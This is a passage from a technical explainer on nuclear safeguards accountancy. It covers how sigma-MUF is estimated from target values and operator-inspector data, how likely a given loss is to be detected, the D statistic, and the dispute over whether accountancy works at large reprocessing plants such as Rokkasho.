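| Total | | | | 0.080 | 2.454 |

The stratum contributes 0.080 + 2.454 = 2.534 kg² to the variance of MUF, if nothing on the output side shares its errors. The standard deviation is 1.59 kg, or 0.10 per cent of the plutonium. The manual's error figures for the same powder give 1.67 kg.

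If the accountant took the three totals (0.03, 0.1 and 0.18 per cent) and treated them as random, the result would be 0.32 kg.

The accountant can also use the target values to compare ways of measuring the powder before buying equipment. In the table below, gravimetry means converting the plutonium to a compound of known composition and weighing it. Titration means measuring how much of a reagent the plutonium reacts with.

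| Method | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Standard deviation for the stratum (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Samples, isotope dilution | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.59 |
| Samples, titration | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.34 |
| Neutron counter on every can | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.70 |

Gravimetry is the best of the four, but its target value applies only to plutonium oxide with very few impurities. The neutron counter needs no samples, but its uncertainty is almost as large as the 8 kg of a significant quantity. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from systematic error, so counting every can several times would barely reduce it.

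The missing systematic error of sampling weakens all the rows that use samples, because "not defined" does not mean zero. If the error were 0.05 per cent, the isotope dilution figure would rise from 1.59 to 1.77 kg, and if it were 0.1 per cent, to 2.21 kg. In the manual's version of this plant, the systematic error of sampling the finished pellets supplies about a fifth of the variance of MUF. The ITV table has no systematic value for sampling that kind of pellet, so an accountant who used zero would omit that fifth without noticing. A guess with a stated reason is better than zero until someone does a small study of repeated samples, which would be a better source.

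### Target values or a plant's own performance

ITVs describe what a typical plant should achieve, while sigma-MUF is supposed to describe what errors this plant actually produced. The reprocessing plant in the IAEA manual shows what happens when the two differ. It measures 40 input batches of about 10 kg of plutonium, with a random error of 1.09 per cent and a systematic error of 0.44 per cent per batch. The corresponding target values are lower:

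| Step | Random (%) | Systematic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, older tank | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Density of the solution | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Isotope dilution, hot cell, undiluted | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 0.47 | 0.35 |

With the target values, the uncertainty of the year's input falls from 1.89 to 1.43 kg, and sigma-MUF for the whole plant falls from 2.59 to 2.27 kg. But the plant's measurements have not improved, so if its accountant reported 2.27 kg, ordinary measurement errors would push MUF outside the expected range more often than they should.

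Replacing the old tank with one that meets the target values for a new plant would reduce the uncertainty of the input only from 1.43 to 1.24 kg. The new tank's errors are much lower, but sampling and analysis would account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

Target values can also be too large. In the manual's uranium fuel plant, the systematic errors of the powder and pellet analyses are 0.057 and 0.034 per cent, and sigma-MUF is 212 kg. The target value for titration of pure uranium compounds is 0.1 per cent. Using it for both analyses would raise the calculated sigma-MUF to 366 kg. A MUF of 400 kg, nearly twice the plant's real sigma-MUF, would then look ordinary.

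That calculation treats the two analyses as unrelated. If the plant used one titration method for powder and pellets, and both had the same relative error, the error would almost cancel and sigma-MUF would be 140 kg. The IAEA's tables give the sizes of errors, but no table of typical values can show which measurements at a particular plant share them, since that depends on who calibrated what and when.

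So a plant's own performance is the better basis for its sigma-MUF, provided that the performance has been measured and the evidence is good. Alique and colleagues cite an example in which a sigma-MUF calculated from known causes of error was many times smaller than one based on the 2010 ITVs. They warn that such calculations usually leave something out, and that relying on them alone would lead to too many false alarms.

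The IAEA has traditionally preferred to estimate measurement errors by comparing operators' and inspectors' results, and uses ITVs when it has too few comparisons. The European Commission's inspectors have instead mainly analysed the operators' own data, after checking how the operators arrived at their uncertainties.

The reason to keep using ITVs is that an operator's error estimates may be wrong, or may be accurate but reflect poor measurements. Careless measurements increase a plant's sigma-MUF, and if inspectors accept the larger value, a real loss becomes harder to detect. An operator who wanted to hide a loss would have a reason to measure carelessly. Alique and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimated errors with the ITVs and tracking those errors over time.

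A plant may still have a good reason to miss a target. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications* (2002), from Savannah River Site, an American nuclear weapons site, treats the ITVs as a general benchmark for acceptable method performance. But in some cases it accepts larger errors, or methods that the ITVs do not include, depending on the material and the purpose of the measurement. For instance, a waste stream with 0.4 kg of plutonium a year does not need the best available analysis.

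An accountant can calculate sigma-MUF from the plant's own measurement errors and again from the ITVs, with the same assumptions about which errors are shared. MUF should be compared with the first figure, and the difference between the two shows how much of sigma-MUF the plant could avoid by meeting the targets. At the reprocessing plant, bringing the input measurements up to the target values would reduce sigma-MUF by about 0.3 kg, which the operator can weigh against the cost of a better sampler or laboratory. If a plant's own errors are well below the targets, the inspector should ask for the measurements behind them and check that they cover several calibrations and ordinary working days.

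## Estimating error sizes from operator and inspector data

Sigma-MUF can be no better than the standard deviations that go into it, whether they come from a plant's own errors or the published target values. Specialists estimate those standard deviations in two ways. In the bottom-up approach, which laboratories use under the GUM, they estimate the error in each step of a measurement and combine the errors. In the top-down approach, they compare different people's results for the same items and calculate how large the errors must be to explain the disagreements.

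### Bottom-up estimates

A bottom-up estimate starts from the equation that turns an instrument's reading into a result. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the equation for a neutron detector that measures the uranium-235 in fresh fuel assemblies. The detector sends neutrons into the fuel and counts pairs of neutrons that arrive almost together, which are a sign of fission. The grams of uranium-235 per centimetre of fuel are:

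X = kY ÷ (a₁ − a₂kY)

Y is the rate at which pairs arrive, a₁ and a₂ come from calibration, and k is the product of six correction factors for the item, the detector and the neutron source. The analyst estimates an uncertainty for Y, a₁, a₂ and each of the six factors, then combines these nine uncertainties using the Taylor approximation or simulation.

Calibration is often the weak point because staff typically have only three to ten standards. An error in the fitted values of a₁ and a₂ affects every later result until the next calibration, so it acts as a systematic error. Bonner and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of a simple calibration with five standards and found that the usual approximate formulas poorly predicted both the bias and the total error of the results. They therefore recommend simulating the calibration instead.

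### Top-down estimates from paired data

The simplest comparison is between repeated measurements by one method. In an example from the IAEA manual, staff weigh five cans of uranium dioxide powder 26 times in all. The scatter among the readings for each can gives a random standard deviation of 8.5 g. Estimating the scale's systematic error requires a second, independent measurement, because repeated weighings do not reveal it.

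Inspectors provide one when they remeasure some of the operator's items. The operator has often used chemical analysis, while the inspector uses a portable radiation detector. Inspections last about a week and take place once or a few times a year, so analysts combine several years of these paired data. They treat each inspection as a group and use this model for each party:

measured value = true value × (1 + group error + item error)

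The group error is a short-term systematic error that affects every item in one inspection. The item error is random. Subtracting the inspector's value from the operator's and dividing by the true value gives:

relative difference = (operator's group error − inspector's group error) + (operator's item error − inspector's item error)

The true amount cancels, so the items can differ in size. In practice, analysts divide by the operator's value because nobody knows the true one. This works if the operator's errors are small. Analysts also have to assume that the operator has not falsified the data.

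### A worked example with three inspections

In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues give simulated differences for three inspections of ten items each. They set the standard deviations of the group and item parts of the difference at 1 per cent each, so readers can compare an analyst's estimates with the true values.

| Inspection | Relative differences, lowest to highest (%) | Mean (%) | Sum of squared deviations from the mean |
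|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66, −0.52, −0.35, −0.17, −0.15, −0.06, 0.35, 1.70, 1.72, 2.35 | 0.421 | 10.60 |
| 2 | −2.38, −1.67, −1.65, −1.36, −1.28, −1.14, −1.12, −0.03, 0.40, 0.52 | −0.971 | 8.22 |
| 3 | −1.63, −1.50, −1.43, −1.19, −1.12, −1.04, −0.63, −0.34, 0.07, 0.19 | −0.862 | 3.83 |

The technique for separating the two kinds of error is called analysis of variance. All ten differences from one inspection share the same group error, so only the item errors make them scatter around their mean. The random variance is therefore the total of the last column divided by 27, which is the 30 differences minus one for each mean:

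random variance = 22.65 ÷ 27 = 0.839

The random standard deviation is the square root, 0.92 per cent.

The group errors make the three means differ from each other. The variance of the means is 0.599 (the sum of their squared deviations from the overall mean, divided by 2). But some of that is leftover random error, because averaging ten items reduces the random variance only to a tenth. Subtracting this part leaves the systematic variance:

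systematic variance = 0.599 − 0.839 ÷ 10 = 0.515

The systematic standard deviation is 0.72 per cent, further from the true value of 1 per cent than the random estimate is.

The calculation uses only deviations from means, so neither estimate would change if all 30 differences were 2 percentage points higher. A long-term error that is the same at every inspection therefore affects neither estimate. It appears only in the overall mean difference, which is −0.47 per cent here.

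### One draw per inspection

The systematic estimate is less reliable because the 30 differences contain 30 item errors but only three group errors. Leaving out one inspection at a time shows how much the result depends on each group error:

| Inspections used | Random (%) | Systematic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.82 | 0 |

The means of inspections 2 and 3 happen to differ by less than expected from random error alone, so the subtraction gives a negative variance, which analysts replace with zero. An accountant with only those two inspections might conclude that there was no short-term systematic error.

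With all three inspections, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the random standard deviation is 0.72 to 1.25 per cent, and an approximate interval for the systematic standard deviation is 0.3 to 4.9 per cent.

For normally distributed errors, the relative uncertainty of an estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2f), where f is the number of independent deviations used in the estimate. The random estimate has f = groups × (items per group − 1). The systematic estimate has only f = groups − 1, and leftover random error makes its uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

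| Inspections × items | Uncertainty of random estimate | Uncertainty of systematic estimate, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 3 × 10 | 14% | 50% |
| 5 × 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 5 × 100 | 3% | 35% |
| 25 × 2 | 14% | 14% |

Measuring 100 items per inspection instead of ten does not improve the last column. Spreading 50 measurements over 25 inspections would be much better. At one inspection a year, however, this would take 25 years, and the plant would probably have replaced its instruments by then.

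The simulations by Bonner and colleagues agree with this pattern. With five inspections of ten items, the operator's estimated systematic standard deviation had an uncertainty of about 50 per cent. The estimated random standard deviation had an uncertainty of 11 per cent for normally distributed errors and between 8 and 37 per cent for other distributions.

### Separating the operator's errors from the inspector's

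The estimates of 0.92 and 0.72 per cent include both parties' errors, but calculating sigma-MUF requires only the operator's. For example, if the operator's random error is 1 per cent and the inspector's is 5 per cent, the difference between their measurements has a standard deviation of 5.1 per cent. Using that figure for the operator would overstate the operator's random error fivefold.

The statistician Frank Grubbs published a way to separate the two in 1948. Within one inspection, the group errors are constant and do not add to the scatter. For errors that add to the true amount, this leaves:

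variance of operator's values = variance of true amounts + operator's random variance

variance of inspector's values = variance of true amounts + inspector's random variance

covariance of the two sets of values = variance of true amounts

The covariance between the operator's and inspector's readings estimates how much the true plutonium content varies from can to can, because both parties get higher readings on a can with more plutonium than average, while their random errors are unrelated. Subtracting this covariance from the variance of each party's readings estimates that party's random error variance.

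The IAEA manual applies the method to two laboratory techniques instead of two parties. Chemists determine the percentage of uranium in samples of grinder sludge from 18 containers, once by titration and once by spectrophotometry, which measures how much light a solution absorbs.

| | Titration | Spectrophotometry |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the results | 3.433 | 5.752 |
| Covariance | 1.317 | 1.317 |
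| Random variance | 2.116 | 4.434 |
| Random standard deviation (percentage points) | 1.45 | 2.11 |

Titration looks more precise, but the manual warns that such estimates may be "of disappointing quality". Bonner and colleagues give a formula for how much they vary. If a is the random variance of the method in question, b that of the other method, t the variance of the true amounts and n the number of pairs:

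variance of the estimate = (2a² + ab + at + bt) ÷ (n − 1)

This gives a standard deviation of 1.26 for the titration estimate of 2.116 and 1.84 for the spectrophotometry estimate of 4.434. With only 18 pairs, we therefore cannot be confident that titration is better.

The formula also shows a problem for sigma-MUF. Paired data give the least precise estimate of the operator's random variance when the operator measures well and the inspector does not, which is common when an inspector uses a portable detector. Suppose again that the operator's random error is 1 per cent, the inspector's is 5 per cent, and the true amounts vary by 1 per cent. With five inspections of ten items, the estimate of the inspector's random variance has an uncertainty of about 22 per cent, but the estimate of the operator's has an uncertainty of 108 per cent because the inspector's much larger errors obscure it.

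Variances estimated from paired operator and inspector data can be negative. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) includes real data on drums of uranium dioxide powder, with four pairs from each of three inspections. In two of the inspections, the inspector's readings tended to fall as the operator's rose, so the covariance, which is used to estimate the variance of the true amounts, was negative. The procedure in the IAEA manual replaces a negative covariance with zero. If the estimate of one party's random variance is negative, the procedure sets it to zero and assigns the whole variance of the differences to the other party.

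A third measurement of each item helps more than these repairs. The true amount then cancels from the difference between any two methods, and the variances of the three sets of differences are enough to find each method's random variance:

random variance of method 1 = (variance of 1 − 2 + variance of 1 − 3 − variance of 2 − 3) ÷ 2

In the manual's example, three laboratories analyse turnings from a zirconium-uranium billet. The variances of the differences between pairs of laboratories are 43.7, 12.5 and 35.8, so the first laboratory's random variance is 10.2, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

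Splitting the systematic error between the two methods is harder. The manual compares two methods of analysing plutonium nitrate solution from 20 containers, whose results differ on average by 0.0425 percentage points of plutonium. After allowing for random error, the two systematic variances add up to 0.000862. Dividing this total between the methods requires either outside knowledge, such as a known value for one variance, or an assumption that the variances are equal. The total comes from a single draw of each method's systematic error, so it could easily be several times too small.

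Analysts can also use what they already know about error sizes. In approximate Bayesian computation, a computer draws thousands of trial error sizes from a range the analyst considers plausible, simulates paired data for each, and keeps those whose simulated data most resemble the real data. The spread of the error sizes it keeps shows how uncertain the estimate is, and none of them can be negative. In tests by Bonner and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so. But when the true error sizes varied 1.3 times as widely as the analyst had assumed, the intervals contained the true value only about 90 per cent of the time.

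### The uncertainty of sigma-MUF

An error in one standard deviation affects sigma-MUF in proportion to that source's share of the variance. If the estimates are independent, then approximately:

relative uncertainty of sigma-MUF = √(sum of (share of variance × relative uncertainty of the standard deviation)²)

In the IAEA manual's reprocessing plant, the systematic errors of the input and product measurements account for 46 and 33 per cent of the variance. If every systematic standard deviation in the plant has an uncertainty of 50 per cent and every random one 30 per cent, the formula gives an uncertainty of 29 per cent in sigma-MUF, or about 0.7 kg on a value of 2.6 kg. A MUF of 5 kg could then be between 1.5 and 2.7 times sigma-MUF.

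### Effects on false alarms and detection

Inspectors use the same estimates to decide when a difference is large enough to investigate. For normally distributed errors, a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations gives 5 per cent false alarms in a test for overstatement if the standard deviation is correct. According to the overview by Burr and colleagues, when the standard deviation is estimated from three inspections of ten items and random and systematic errors are equally large, the probability that the actual false-alarm rate is 5 per cent or less is only 0.38.

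The worked example is one of the unlucky cases. Its estimated total standard deviation is 1.16 per cent instead of 1.41, so the threshold is too low and the false-alarm rate is about 9 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of staying within 5 per cent, the inspector would have to replace 1.65 with a larger multiplier. The size depends on how the systematic error compares with the random one, which the inspector does not know exactly:

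| Systematic ÷ random standard deviation | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 4.23 |

The larger multiplier also makes falsification harder to detect. In the worked example, the correct threshold would give a 95 per cent chance of catching an item that the operator had overstated by 4.7 per cent. With a multiplier of 2.94, that chance falls to about 81 per cent. Avoiding any assumption about the shape of the error distribution would require data from 130 inspections.

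In 2016, Burr and colleagues studied how much past data an inspector needs to plan the next inspection. In their simulation, a plant has 200 items of about 1 kg each. The inspector remeasures some of them and multiplies the average difference by 200 to estimate how much the operator has overstated the total. The goal is a 95 per cent chance of detecting an overstatement of 8 kg, with 5 per cent false alarms. With random errors of 1 per cent for the operator and 5 per cent for the inspector, and systematic errors a tenth as large, the inspector needs to remeasure 22 items.

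The inspector has to estimate these error sizes from earlier inspections. Across 100,000 simulated histories, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the calculated number of items was 12.9 for histories of two inspections with two pairs each. It was between 6.3 and 8.0 for five larger history sizes, up to five inspections with 100 pairs each. Burr and colleagues conclude that two inspections of two pairs each are too few, and consider three or five inspections of ten pairs each feasible with reasonable resources.

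If an inspector remeasured nine items instead of 22 and set the threshold as though the goal had been met, the false-alarm rate would be about 13 per cent and the detection probability about 87 per cent.

Bonner and colleagues studied the effect on sequences of material balances. They simulated a plant that closes its balance every month for a year and loses material in four consecutive months, each time by one standard deviation of a monthly MUF. They then varied the error sizes, with an uncertainty of 30 per cent for random and 50 per cent for systematic standard deviations, and recalculated the detection probability of 13 statistical tests. Four of them show the range of results:

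| Test | Detection probability with known errors | 95% range with uncertain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each month's MUF separately | 0.15 | 0.09–0.41 |
| Running total of MUF | 0.50 | 0.11–0.92 |
| Each month's MUF, minus the value predicted from earlier months | 0.82 | 0.59–0.99 |
| Page's test on those adjusted values | 1.0 | 0.96–1.0 |

Page's test adds up the adjusted values after subtracting a fixed allowance from each, and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. The test looks robust here, but it detects the loss almost every time, so it could weaken considerably before its detection probability fell noticeably. For a plant with a tenth of the inventory, where systematic errors in the flows matter more, the test detects this pattern of loss with a probability of only 0.18 even when the error sizes are known.

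### Why top-down estimates are often larger

Top-down estimates often exceed bottom-up ones for the same method. In the earlier example of measuring uranium enrichment by gamma rays, the overview by Burr and colleagues gives top-down random errors of 2 to 4 per cent for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium dioxide, compared with a bottom-up estimate of at most about 1 per cent from known causes. The total error for some other items was 4 to 20 per cent.

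The bottom-up calculation assumes that each item is measured in the same geometry as the calibration standards, that its material is uniform, and that its container walls absorb the same share of gamma rays as the standards' walls. Real drums can violate all three. If a millimetre of steel absorbs about 11 per cent of the gamma rays, a drum with a wall 0.2 mm thicker than the standard's would give a result about 2.4 per cent too low.

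Repeating the measurement on that drum would not reveal the error, because the wall thickness stays the same. The next drum may have a thinner wall, so the error varies from drum to drum and appears as random error in paired data. Specialists call it an item-specific bias. Because of this bias, a detector can give very consistent readings for one drum while its differences from the operator's values still vary between drums.

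Other causes, such as changes in a plant's temperature or background radiation during an inspection, have less to do with the items. Croft and Burr also list inadequate training, measurements outside the range that staff have tested, and software with outdated built-in half-lives.

A gap between the two estimates may also be due to chance. In one simulated example in the overview, with no hidden errors, the bottom-up estimate of the standard deviation of the difference was 11 per cent and the top-down estimate was 12 per cent. The top-down estimate came from three inspections of ten items, and its 95 per cent interval ran from 7 to 21 per cent. With so little data, even a top-down estimate 1.5 times the bottom-up one would be weak evidence of a missing cause.

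If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the analyst should look for the cause, starting with differences between the plant's items and the calibration standards. Until someone finds it, the top-down figure is the safer one for sigma-MUF, provided that the analyst has separated out the inspector's share of the error. That figure can still be too small if the operator and inspector calibrate against the same faulty standard, because the shared error cancels when their results are subtracted and would show up only in a comparison with an independent standard.

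## How much missing material a given sigma-MUF can reveal

An inspector who sees a MUF of 5 kg has to decide whether measurement error could explain it. That decision and the chance of noticing a real loss both depend on sigma-MUF. The usual formula treats sigma-MUF as exactly known, although it is calculated from estimated error sizes.

### The detection formula

If nothing is missing and the errors are normally distributed, MUF scatters around zero with a standard deviation of σ (sigma-MUF). The inspector chooses a cut-off of z × σ and investigates any MUF above it. If z is 1.645, measurement error alone will push MUF over the cut-off 5 per cent of the time, which is the false-alarm probability. The test is one-sided because a loss raises MUF.

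If M kilograms are missing, MUF scatters around M instead of zero. The probability that it exceeds the cut-off is:

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.645) is 0.95.

The mixed-oxide plant in the IAEA manual has a sigma-MUF of 3.276 kg, so the cut-off is 5.39 kg. If 8 kg of plutonium is missing, the detection probability is:

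Φ(8/3.276 − 1.645) = Φ(0.797) = 0.79

A loss of exactly 5.39 kg would go undetected half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to put MUF below the cut-off as above it.

For a detection probability of 95 per cent, M/σ − 1.645 must equal 1.645, so M must be 3.29σ. This is 10.8 kg for the mixed-oxide plant. To detect 8 kg with the same probability, the plant would need a sigma-MUF of 2.43 kg or less.

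The inspector can improve detection by lowering the cut-off, but this also causes more false alarms. The table gives the chance of detecting 8 kg at the mixed-oxide plant and at a plant with a sigma-MUF of 80 kg.

| False-alarm probability | z | Detection, σ = 3.276 kg | Detection, σ = 80 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 55% | 1% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 79% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 95% | 23% |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitably small false-alarm probability, since inspectors have to investigate every alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues for accepting more false alarms, as travellers do at airport security. This would help at the mixed-oxide plant but achieve little at the other plant, where an 8 kg loss would set off the alarm only slightly more often than no loss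 at all.

### Where a sigma-MUF of 80 kg comes from

The glossary lists the expected uncertainties that the IAEA set in the 1970s for closing the balance at each type of plant.

| Type of plant | Expected relative standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% |
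| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

Analysts usually apply these percentages to a plant's throughput. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, from which it could recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). A sigma-MUF of 1 per cent of that plutonium would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With one balance a year and a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95 per cent probability would be 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg.

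A reprocessing plant with a 1 per cent uncertainty could reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium only if it handled no more than about 243 kg per balance period. Rokkasho's uncertainty would have to fall to 0.03 per cent for it to do so at full throughput. The expected values are old, so a modern plant may well do better than 1 per cent, but even with an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent, the detection probability would be only 13 per cent.

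The mixed-oxide plant's calculated sigma-MUF is 0.21 per cent of its input, below the 0.5 per cent expected for a plant of its type. At the expected value, sigma-MUF would be 7.7 kg and the chance of detecting 8 kg of missing material would fall from 79 to 27 per cent.

### Larger plants

A significant quantity is a fixed number of kilograms, but sigma-MUF increases with the size of the plant. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) models three plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel, with the same measurement errors but different numbers of batches. At an enrichment of 3 per cent, a significant quantity was 2,500 kg of uranium, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. The last column shows the result of applying the detection formula to the paper's values of sigma-MUF, assuming a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and no error in the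 enrichment.

| Throughput (tonnes of uranium a year) | Sigma-MUF (kg) | Sigma-MUF as a share of throughput | Chance of detecting a 2,500 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 596 | 0.298% | 99% |
| 400 | 1,189 | 0.297% | 68% |
| 600 | 1,781 | 0.297% | 40% |

Sigma-MUF almost doubled when the throughput doubled from 200 to 400 tonnes. If all the errors had been random, it would have risen only to about 843 kg. This implies that random errors account for only about 1 per cent of the variance at the smallest plant.

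The size of the inventory had less effect. Raising it from 34 to 81 per cent of a year's throughput increased sigma-MUF by about a quarter.

### Longer periods

Inspectors can add up the MUFs of several periods to look for a loss too small to notice in any one of them. The glossary calls this total "cumulative MUF". But the errors also add up. Over n years, the random variance grows in proportion to n, as in the three-year total for the reprocessing plant. So does the short-term systematic variance if those errors take new values each year. The long-term systematic variance grows in proportion to n².

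For the mixed-oxide plant, the three variances in one year are 0.449, 3.360 and 6.920 kg². Leaving aside the small effect of the inventories, the variance over four years is:

4 × 0.449 + 4 × 3.360 + 16 × 6.920 = 125.96 kg²

The standard deviation of the four-year total MUF is 11.2 kg. An inspector who treated the four years as independent would multiply one year's variance by four and get a standard deviation of 6.6 kg. A cut-off set from that figure to give 5 per cent false alarms would give about 17 per cent.

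| Years added together | Sigma of the total (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg in all | Chance of detecting 8 kg every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 5.94 | 38% | 85% |
| 4 | 11.2 | 18% | 89% |
| 10 | 27.0 | 9% | 91% |

The third column shows why stealing slowly gives a thief an advantage. A thief who takes 2 kg a year for four years obtains a significant quantity, with only an 18 per cent chance that the four-year total sets off an alarm.

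If a thief takes 8 kg every year, the probability that this test detects the loss levels off at about 92 per cent as the years add up, because a lasting measurement bias has the same effect on the total as a steady loss. The long-term errors have a standard deviation of 2.63 kg a year, and collecting more years of data with the same methods doesn't reduce it.

### Why closing the balance more often does not reveal a slow loss

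Monthly balances are no better than annual ones at detecting a slow loss. Shorter balance periods have smaller flows and therefore smaller values of sigma-MUF, but the amount lost per period also shrinks.

Suppose a plant has an annual sigma-MUF of 4 kg, all from random errors in its receipts and shipments. Each quarter then has a sigma-MUF of 2 kg. With four tests a year instead of one, the inspector must raise z to 2.23 each quarter to keep the false-alarm probability at 5 per cent for the year.

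| Pattern of an 8 kg loss | One annual test | Four quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg each quarter | 64% | 37% |
| 8 kg in one quarter | 64% | 96% |

Quarterly balances are much better at detecting a sudden loss and show roughly when it happened, but they are worse at detecting a loss spread over the year.

According to Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed the general result that if the inspector doesn't know how a thief will divide up the loss, the best test for a slow loss over a fixed time uses the sum of the MUFs. This is the same as closing the balance once at the end. Dividing a plant into smaller areas has the same drawback as closing the balance more often. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later showed that the limitation remains when there are systematic errors.

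Inspectors can detect losses better when they have some idea of the pattern of loss. In the simulations by Bonner and colleagues, a loss confined to four months of the year stood out when the analyst compared each month with earlier ones. If a loss continues at a constant rate from the first month, the analyst has no months without loss to use for comparison.

### D, the check on the operator's figures

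So far we have assumed that the operator's records are honest. But an operator can hide a loss from MUF by overstating the ending inventory. Inspectors can discover the false entry only by measuring the material themselves, and they summarise the results in the D statistic.

For each stratum, the inspector scales up the average operator–inspector difference from a random sample of items. To get D for the whole plant, the inspector adds the differences for receipts and beginning inventory and subtracts those for shipments and ending inventory, just as in MUF. D is therefore the operator's MUF minus the MUF calculated from the inspector's measurements. Rearranging this gives:

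MUF − D = inspector's estimate of MUF

Without measurement errors, the three statistics would respond to an 8 kg removal as follows:

| What the operator does with the records | MUF (kg) | D (kg) | MUF − D (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them honest | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Overstates the ending inventory by 4 kg | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Overstates the ending inventory by 8 kg | 0 | −8 | 8 |

The glossary calls the first method "diversion into MUF" and the last "diversion into D". An operator who splits the loss between them might keep both MUF and D below their cut-offs, but MUF − D would still include the full 8 kg.

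This protection can make missing material harder to detect. The inspector often uses portable instruments, measures only some of the items, and has to extrapolate to the rest, so MUF − D can have a much larger standard deviation than MUF. If the standard deviation were twice as large at the mixed-oxide plant, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would fall from 79 to 34 per cent.

Reardon and colleagues also found that, in their fuel plants, the probability of detecting a diverter who used a combination of MUF and D tended to fall below the 95 per cent goal unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. Most of the error variance came from verifying the finished product. In one case, inspectors measured the uranium in finished fuel with an error of 1 per cent. If that error is systematic, it amounts to 2,000 kg of uranium over a year's output of 200 tonnes, nearly the 2,500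 kg they are trying to detect.

MUF − D can miss losses too. If inspectors measure nothing in a stratum, they use the operator's value, so a false entry there changes neither D nor MUF − D. Operators can also hide a loss in entries that inspectors rarely check, such as waste. An operator who removes 8 kg and records 8 kg of fictitious discards brings MUF back to its normal value. The glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" and recommends watching for unusual trends in them.

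### American limits

Part 74 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations limits sigma-MUF itself to 0.125 per cent of active inventory for one class of plants. If the mixed-oxide plant's sigma-MUF were exactly at that limit, 4.12 kg, the plant would have a 62 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

At a plant that received and shipped 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, these flows alone would bring the active inventory to 16 tonnes and set the limit at 20 kg. This is a quarter of the 80 kg implied by the IAEA's expected uncertainty, but inspectors would still have only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. A percentage limit gives operators a reason to measure well, but the smallest loss that inspectors can detect under it increases with the size of the plant.

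### The dispute over large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology focused on this problem in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* As Lyman recounts, Miller calculated that with annual inventories and a 1 per cent uncertainty, Rokkasho could lose 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year, which is why it is slightly lower than 263 kg.

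Lyman describes 246 kg as the amount a diversion must exceed before anyone could conclude with 95 per cent certainty that it had happened. This overstates the problem somewhat. The alarm threshold would be a MUF of about 123 kg, and a loss of that size would trigger the alarm half the time. But 123 kg is still about 15 significant quantities, and the IAEA's goal for plutonium separated from spent fuel is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

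The IAEA knew that accountancy could not meet its goal at large plants. For a time it used a relaxed standard based on the same 3.29σ formula, so a plant with poor measurements had an easier target. According to Lyman, the term for this standard had disappeared from the IAEA's criteria by 1991. He suggests that dropping it may have concealed how little accountancy could detect.

Defenders of safeguards at these plants reply that inspectors do not depend on the annual balance alone. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and monitor the process. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a talk at an IAEA symposium, concedes Miller's main point for four large plutonium plants at one Japanese site. It describes standard accountancy there as insufficient for high confidence in timely detection and calls for additional measures.

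How much these measures help depends on where the plutonium is. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, by an IAEA author, describes the spent fuel pond and the plutonium store as relatively simple to verify, because the material there stays put. The process in between is difficult to verify. Since late 1990, inspectors have followed individual batches through the first stages of the plant and used near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps the records current and inspectors evaluate balances much more often than once a year. *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* describes programs that test the resulting series of MUF, D and MUF − D values.

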